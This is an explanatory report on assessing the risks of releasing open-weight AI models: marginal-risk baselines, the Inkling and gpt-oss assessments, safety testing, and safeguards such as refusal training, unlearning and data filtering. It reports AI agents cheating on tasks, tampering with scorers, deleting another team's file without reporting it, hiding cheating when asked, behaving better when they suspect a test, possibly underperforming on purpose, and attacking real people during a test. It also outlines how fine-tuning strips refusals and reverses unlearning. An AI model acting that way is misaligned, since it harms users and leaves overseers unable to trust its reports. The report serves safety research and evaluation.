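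Somebody who downloads Inkling from Hugging Face accepts a standard licence and may never deal with Thinking Machines, so the two seem unlikely to negotiate a written agreement. The bank would mostly have to rely on published documents and its own tests. Inkling's model card describes the training data only in general terms, as public material, third-party material and synthetic data. According to the card, the model may work less well for languages, dialects and groups that were rare in that data, but the bank has to find out for itself whether this applies to its customers.

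The bank can test its own copy in private, and the results stay valid. Thinking Machines distributes Inkling in full and in a compressed form that needs less than a third of the memory. Compression can alter a model's answers, so the bank should test the form it will run. If another company fine-tuned the model before the bank received it, the bank needs information from that company too.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

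A developer about to publish weights cannot fill in the bank's table for thousands of deployers it has never met. For severe misuse, however, it can try to estimate how much harm the release itself would add:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a certain kind of attack would happen 11 times a year with the release and 10 times without it, and each attack does $2 million of damage on average, the marginal risk is $2 million a year.

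The first half of the formula depends on how people will use a model they do not have yet, while the second half can draw on history. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, an influential 2024 paper, set out a six-step method, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The assessor specifies the threat, analyses the existing risk and the existing defences without open models, presents evidence of what the release would add, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper applied this method to earlier studies of open models and found that many lacked the evidence it requires. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with baselines for existing risk.

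*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the level of risk that would exist without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, with experts reviewing the figures. The method is a poor fit for loss of human control over AI systems, because there is no historical data on this risk from before such systems existed.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a model's estimated impact. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Suppose there would be 10 attacks a year if nobody had modern AI, and 19 if the new model were the only one available. Against the pre-AI baseline, the model adds nine attacks a year. But if attackers already use other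 models and carry out 20 attacks a year, and the release would raise this to 21, the model adds only one against the post-AI baseline.

Risk measured against a post-AI baseline, which includes existing AI systems, comes closer to what a decision to release would change. A pre-AI baseline gives a better guide to how dangerous the model is in itself, and the measured risk does not shrink when a rival releases a more dangerous model. Developers do not always specify which baseline they mean. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that they use various baselines, including human performance.

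Some developers also take competitors' behaviour into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's framework for allowing a comparison with competitors to justify deployment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a fixed historical standard is clear and consistent but could hold back a developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It says a moving baseline avoids this problem but may let risk rise gradually.

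### When small increases add up

Suppose there are 10 attacks a year, and ten developers release models one after another. Each model raises the yearly number by 10 per cent. The first release adds one attack a year, and the tenth raises the total from 23.6 to 25.9 (10 × 1.1¹⁰). Each developer could truthfully report that its model added only 10 per cent to the existing risk, even though the ten releases together more than doubled the number of attacks.

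The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that incremental increases in risk from one release to the next could eventually lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone intending it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

A limit on the total would catch the problem earlier. If the limit were 15 attacks a year, the fifth release would exceed it by raising the total from 14.6 to 16.1. But the fifth developer could fairly object that it was being restricted because of the first four releases. If it withheld its model and a sixth developer released one, the total would rise anyway. A cumulative limit therefore needs either some agreement among developers or a regulator.

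Defenders of the marginal approach reply, as in the argument for publishing Heron, that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers already have a similar one. On this view, the total compounds only if each new model is more capable, cheaper or easier to misuse than those before it. Defences can also improve. If they cut attacks by 5 per cent after each release in the example, there would be about 16 attacks at the end instead of 26. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes the marginal approach as valuable because it helps keep restrictions in proportion to the risk.

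An impact assessment should also count benefits. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that open models give start-ups, teachers and governments tools that would otherwise be unavailable to them. A fair comparison should count only the benefits a release adds, as it does with risks. If a release adds little risk because attackers can already get a similar model, legitimate users can probably get that model as well. Any extra benefit then has to come from what makes the new model different, such as a freer licence or better support for a neglected language.

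The reply works less well for accidents. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that accidental harm, such as harm from bad health advice, is likely to grow with the number of users. A company that weakens its safeguards because a rival has done so exposes its own users to that harm, even if the rival's users already face it.

Critics also object on moral grounds. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that everyone else doing something is a poor excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk. It criticizes individual developers less than the habit of treating this reasoning as normal, because developers could instead coordinate not to build models with unacceptable risks. This is a strong argument for a common limit, but it gives less guidance to a developer that has to decide before one exists.

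Developers could record both figures, as DeepSeek's policy requires. In the example, the fifth developer would report that its model adds 1.5 attacks a year to what is already happening, and that all five releases together have added about six. The developer can use the first figure to judge what it would achieve by holding back. A government could use the second to judge whether the total has become too high, even if no single company is to blame. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends, more modestly, that developers at least make clear which baseline they have used.

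Even a careful comparison made on the day of release can go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1. The model's stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if somebody got past its safeguards, and later fine-tuning could make it even less safe.

### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. The next day, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how the company had decided that it could publish them. Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This was a fairly narrow post-AI baseline, because it compared the models only with other open-weight models rather than with everything available through an API.

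The company's own tests had three parts. The first tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content, as well as harmful behaviour when the models acted as agents with access to tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would look safe. In all three parts, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

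Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules on general misuse. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Apollo Research looked for signs of loss of control, such as scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Handshake AI's work resembles an impact assessment for one type of use, since people in distress may turn to almost any chatbot.

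Thinking Machines also carried out a fine-tuning study of the models' worst-case capabilities. According to the model cards, the company used variants with suppressed refusals to estimate what the models could do in chemistry, biology and hacking without safeguards. The original Inkling scored 78 per cent on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a public safety test, slightly above the best of the five other open-weight models compared, but the worst-case results matter more for an open-weight release.

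Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the smaller model. Both models still sometimes complied when a user asked for harmful content indirectly or as part of a role-play. The company considered this typical of open-weight models, and advised deployers to add filters and to run their own tests for their use, language and users.

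Thinking Machines said that finding a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, its accessibility, or the ease of customising it could make existing harmful capabilities easier to use. Inkling-Small slightly outscored Inkling on two tests of coding skill, but its compressed version can run on one high-end Nvidia chip, while Inkling's needs at least four. A comparison of capability alone would show almost no difference between the two, even though many more people could afford to run Inkling-Small.

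The assessment was more thorough than a simple comparison of benchmark scores, and using four outside testers makes it more credible. However, the model cards give no figures for the weapons and hacking tests, so readers cannot tell how close the models came to adding material risk. The cards also include no estimate of the cumulative effect of this and earlier releases. The next developer can now include these two models among the open-weight models it compares with its own.

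## What should be tested before each kind of release?

Thinking Machines could conclude that Inkling added little risk only because it could compare Inkling's test results with those of other models. Such tests cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. A model can look safe on one of these and risky on another. For example, it may be able to write dangerous code but refuse nearly every request for it, or it may have modest skills and still delete a user's files without asking.

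### What the tests measure

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. In cybersecurity, testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is harder because the model has to chain many steps to get through a simulated network. In biology, testers mostly use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

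*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods for testing whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Automated tests give the model a fixed set of tasks and score the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and change their approach as they go. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Uplift trials come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they are slow because they need human participants. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

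A propensity test measures what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Testers might give the model an ordinary programming task and see whether it cheats, or tell it that they are about to shut it down and see whether it interferes.

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get forbidden help from a model. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. The security start-up Gray Swan runs public jailbreaking competitions with prizes. In the November 2026 round, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts against Nemotron,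 and about a 26 per cent chance in 100 attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra. The provider of a hosted service might close the attacker's account before they succeeded.

Testers can also measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak. When the UK government announced AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, it said the institute's testers had found some way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

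### The assumed attacker

A realistic test of a closed model attacks the whole service as a customer would find it, because someone trying to misuse the model can reach it only through an account, with every safeguard in place. When the weights are available, people can leave out the filters and train the model not to refuse, so testing only the released version gives little idea of what they could do.

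| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Test with external safeguards on, to see what a customer could obtain, and with them off, to see how much depends on them | Test without external safeguards, and again after fine-tuning aimed at the harm in question |
| What does it tend to do? | Test it with the instructions, tools and monitoring that the service will use | Test the version for release; deployers should repeat the test on any version that somebody has since changed |
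| How well do its safeguards hold? | Try to jailbreak the full service, including its account checks | Try to jailbreak the model alone, and measure how cheaply fine-tuning removes its refusals |

Testers switch off the safeguards of closed models too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it, but AISI warns that these results do not reflect performance in public use, where OpenAI's cyber safeguards are on. Testing without safeguards is still useful because it shows how much damage could follow if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights.

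Attackers differ in more than their access. Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and suggests describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would write this description before they began, much as medical researchers register their plan for a trial. This would make results from different developers easier to compare, and make it harder for a developer to dismiss a worrying result by deciding afterwards that the attacker in the test was unrealistically capable.

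### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mainly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of how dangerous an attacker could make a model. The researchers worked at OpenAI and tested gpt-oss-120b before the company published its weights in August 2025. They made the model as dangerous as they could to measure the result, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

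The imagined attacker had expert staff, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and the ability to collect specialist data, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers chose biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third severe risk that OpenAI tracked, because the model was far from the High level there and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

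The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained its biology and cybersecurity skills with reinforcement learning, OpenAI's strongest method for improving them. For biology, the model practised on specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a browser and a command line, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions. They published only a general description of the training and kept the altered weights private.

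The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High in both domains. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

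In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at answering written questions but was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training specifically for that. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

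The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. Both before and after fine-tuning, gpt-oss clearly outscored the other open-weight models on a new test that used 52 laboratory procedures, which experts had written down from their own work and nobody could find online. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss had before fine-tuning.

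In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and it remained below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Other ways of improving performance added no more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level set. That might be practical for somebody searching downloaded code for flaws, but an attacker who tried hundreds of times on a live system would risk being noticed.

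OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either domain, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI released the weights. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but judged that it would not significantly advance the frontier.

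The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so they compared the worst case for their own model with the ordinary versions of the others. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk. The conclusion about absolute risk is less secure because it depends on the researchers having come close to the model's maximum capability. There was also little room for error in biology, where OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

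### What the worst case can leave out

Other developers of open-weight models have since done related work. Thinking Machines included a fine-tuning study in its assessment of Inkling, and DeepSeek now requires every model it might publish to be evaluated without guardrails. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These exercises differ in what they assume an attacker can do. Testing a model with its filters off shows what it already does, while malicious fine-tuning also shows what somebody could teach it.

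Even a test that uses malicious fine-tuning can underestimate the danger. A government could spend far more than the few million dollars OpenAI assumed, collect better data, or do additional pretraining on the hazardous material that the developer had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues did not try additional pretraining, and their fairly small sets of training tasks included no newly discovered flaws in real software.

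Old weights can also become more useful years later if somebody connects them to better software. In 2025 the researchers gave gpt-oss a browser and a command line, but noted that other studies had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. An attacker could also combine models, using a stronger closed model for steps that look harmless and an open-weight model for steps the closed one refuses. The study did not test such combinations.

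The choice of tests also matters. Most of OpenAI's biology tests measured harmless skills that an attacker would need. A model could pass them and still be unable to guide somebody through a whole attack, or fail them and still help in a way nobody had thought to test. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

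A developer can partly allow for this by requiring a wide margin between the test result and the level it considers intolerable. The developer of a closed model can accept a narrower margin, because it can repeat the tests when better tools appear and restrict access if the results get worse.

### Models that misbehave without being asked

Besides the risk of malicious fine-tuning, both open and closed models can cause harm while doing ordinary tasks for users who don't intend any.

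Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on everyday tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a command line. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space on a shared build system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

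Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the two highest rates belonged to closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent). Google's other models had much lower rates, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A deployer therefore learns little from knowing whether a model is open, or even who made it, and needs results for the exact version it plans to use.

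AISI also found cheating in harder tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in AISI's July 2026 study cheated on cybersecurity tests without being told to, and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. It used another AI model to check each run's records, and because that monitor can miss cases, the real rates may be higher.

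Cheating can also make a capability test misleading. If an agent finds a published solution online, it gets credit for a problem it has not solved. NIST calls this solution contamination and has people check the suspected cases. Testers cannot detect it from the final score, so they have to review what the agent did.

Most tests also examine one agent at a time, although companies increasingly use agents in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat instead, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. An agent that looks reliable when tested alone could therefore behave quite differently in a team.

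### Models that suspect a test

Behaviour tests work best when the model acts as it would in normal use. Models increasingly consider that they might be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when it is testing them. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that a model that notices a test may give the answers testers expect.

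Suppose a model cheats on 1 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test tasks, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 1.4 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real tasks, it will cheat on almost 10 per cent of them. Running the same test more times would make the 1.4 per cent figure more precise, but no closer to the rate on real tasks.

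The 96 per cent figure does not prove that suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better. A model can mention that a situation looks artificial and then act as it would have anyway. Testers can compare the runs where Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion with the rest, but when 96 per cent of runs are in one group, the other is very small. A model may also suspect a test without writing this down. A good result therefore deserves less confidence than a bad one, because misbehaviour by a model that thinks it is being watched is fairly clear evidence of a problem.

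Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by using real data and tools that respond as they normally would. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where there are fewer cues that could make a model respond as if it were being tested. With open weights, this monitoring mostly ends at release, but outside researchers can then examine the weights for signs that the model recognizes tests without showing it in its answers.

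A model might deliberately do badly on capability tests to appear harmless. Malicious fine-tuning should make this harder, because it rewards the model for succeeding at the tasks being tested.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff have the best access to a model. They can see the training data, switch off every safeguard and fine-tune the model on the company's computers before anyone else has a copy. But their employer usually wants to release it. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI chose the tests, the imagined attacker and the threshold, and used the results to decide whether to release its own model.

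A developer can commission outside testers, as Thinking Machines and DeepSeek did. These testers may have skills that the developer lacks, and they have less to gain from a favourable result. But the developer still decides what they receive, how long they have and usually what they may publish. A testing company that hopes for more work also has some reason to avoid antagonising the developer. Gray Swan's tracker avoids part of this problem because Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private and publishes the results for every model it tests.

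Government testers do not have to rely on the developer for income or, when the weights are open, for access. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers rather than through DeepSeek's own service. It used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly. It also committed to its nine tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look worst.

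DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent against 96 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, it scored 44 per cent against 78 per cent. The two assessments could disagree without either side having made an error. DeepSeek chose which results to report, and training towards public tests, even unintentionally, may explain part of the difference.

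The published evaluation covered capability and cost but not safeguards. CAISI did examine safeguards in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered another Chinese open-weight model, and described the safeguard and security results as mixed.

A government has interests of its own, especially when it tests a rival country's models. The American centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also moved closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff's reporting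 to the White House had raised concerns about independence. With an open-weight model, sceptics can at least download the weights and repeat the public parts of the test.

With a closed model, government testers depend on the developer's cooperation for anything beyond ordinary access, and that cooperation can be valuable. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block unauthorised attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI used an AI model to simulate everything that GPT-6 Astra appeared to do, so no real system was at risk.

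Testing without safeguards can be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to take action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then resumed most of its work about the end of September after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run the same kind of test without these precautions.

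Publishing a model's weights makes testing more independent, but only after the developer has decided to release them. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and the American testers at CAISI finished their assessment on 8 July. For those 22 days, anyone could download the model even though CAISI had not finished examining its safeguards. Deployers could use the assessment to choose a model, and defenders could use it to learn what to expect, but it came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish.

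## Which safeguards stay in a model after download?

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets only the protections that are in its weights. A developer can build these in during pretraining, by choosing which texts the model learns from, or afterwards, by training the model to refuse certain requests or lose certain knowledge. The later methods are easier to add because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model from scratch, but outsiders have found them easier to undo.

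### Refusal training

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a nerve agent. Refusal training teaches it to refuse some requests. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters score refusals higher than answers containing such instructions, the model gradually learns to refuse. In adversarial training, the developer also invents jailbreaks and trains the model to resist them.

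Refusal training works fairly well against people who use the model unmodified, especially those who don't try very hard to get around it. But it teaches the model to decline requests without removing the underlying knowledge from the weights. An attacker only has to fine-tune the model to answer, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, and doesn't need to teach it any chemistry. Earlier research had described what fine-tuning adds as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there, which would explain why a little more training can remove it.

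### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to suppress the knowledge itself. Each layer of a model turns text into long lists of numbers, which later layers use to predict the next word. A widely used method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model to produce a random pattern of numbers for text on a hazardous subject and much the same numbers as before for other text. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the numbers for hazardous text away from their original pattern.

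A jailbreak is less useful against such a model, because even if the model answers, the answer will probably be poor. But fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

An attacker may not need hazardous examples to undo a safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

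### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model to resist fine-tuning attacks. In a common version, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on hazardous text, measures how much hazardous knowledge the copy recovers, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. After many rounds, a short fine-tuning run should recover little.

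Casper and colleagues point out that each of these defences has prepared models for only a narrow class of attacks. A real attacker can choose a different attack, for example by changing the data or the speed of learning. Developers of these defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the same defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Defences that lasted longer usually did serious damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency.

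### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave hazardous text out of the training data. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which takes more work than recovering information already in the model.

Hazardous text is hard to find because pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents. Nobody can read them all, and running a large AI model over every one would be expensive. Developers can instead filter in stages. A quick screen, such as a search for words like "pathogen", picks out documents that might be hazardous. A classifier, a small model trained to sort texts, then examines only those.

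Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous.

| | Keyword search alone | Keyword search, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 80,000 | 12,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 70,200 | 3,000 |
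| Recall | 98% | 90% |
| Precision | 12% | 75% |

The keyword search alone would discard 70,200 harmless documents, including many on ordinary medicine. Adding the classifier keeps 67,200 of them, but it also keeps 800 hazardous documents, so the model trains on 1,000 hazardous documents instead of 200. A stricter classifier would remove more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover a bad choice until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

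### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They flagged about 8 per cent of the documents in the pretraining collection because each contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 biological terms. For some models they removed every flagged document, and for others they used a classifier to decide which flagged documents to remove. This second, two-stage method added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training.

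The researchers tested the models with questions about related but fairly harmless biology, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. When the models judged each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered ones scored 24 to 27 per cent, about what they would get by guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, scores fell less, from 43 per cent to between 34 and 37 per cent, perhaps because the models could pick up clues by comparing the answers. Filtering hardly changed their average score on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which was 56 per cent without it and between 56 and 58 per cent with it.

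The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

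Filtering did much less when the hazardous material was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models could then answer well, as the unfiltered one did. An attacker could similarly paste in a paper or connect the model to a search engine. The model may add little when the information is easy to find and understand, since the attacker could read it directly, but it could still help a beginner by explaining a difficult paper. Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model without knowledge of a subject searches as well as one with that knowledge.

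Circuit breaking partly filled this gap. Filtered models that also had it did badly on the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. However, no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The researchers also tried teaching models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added these versions to the training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false papers often improved the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology was enough to help the models find shortcuts in the tests.

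### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. It removed hazardous biology text from the training data with a filter it had already used for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text it used from several biology-related datasets. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in the same way. They trained both models not to refuse, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest.

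The way OpenAI cut the data may explain this. If a fact appears in 40 documents and the developer drops half of them, the model can still learn it from the other 20. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. OpenAI's result may therefore reflect the halving more than the GPT-4o filter. The comparison was also less direct, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data, while the *Deep Ignorance* models were otherwise nearly identical. Wallace and colleagues also saw a possible advantage, since an attacker might not gain much by putting back data whose removal made so little difference.

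Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how a developer does it. Outsiders can rarely check this for commercial models, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the *Deep Ignorance* work, told Fortune (2025) that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

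*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful skills. Much of the harmful capability remained.

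### Larger models and newer attacks

Several experiments in 2026 examined whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Models of that size are too weak on weapons topics for a useful test, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which let them remove a sentence about a disease from a news report and keep the rest.

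In the largest model tested, token filtering reduced medical ability to the level of an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents reduced it only to the level of a model trained with about one 30th. Both effects grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which almost any text can teach, while larger models also learn specialist detail, which they cannot learn if the filter has removed it.

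This is good evidence that filtering does not simply stop working as models get bigger. But Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size. Kyle O'Brien, a co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has warned on the forum LessWrong that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution when it is not. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to hold up as models become more capable. This is compatible with the evidence that filtering still works in bigger models, because filtering may deprive a larger model of more specialist knowledge than a smaller one, while the larger model may still be much better at reasoning from a paper that an attacker puts in its prompt.

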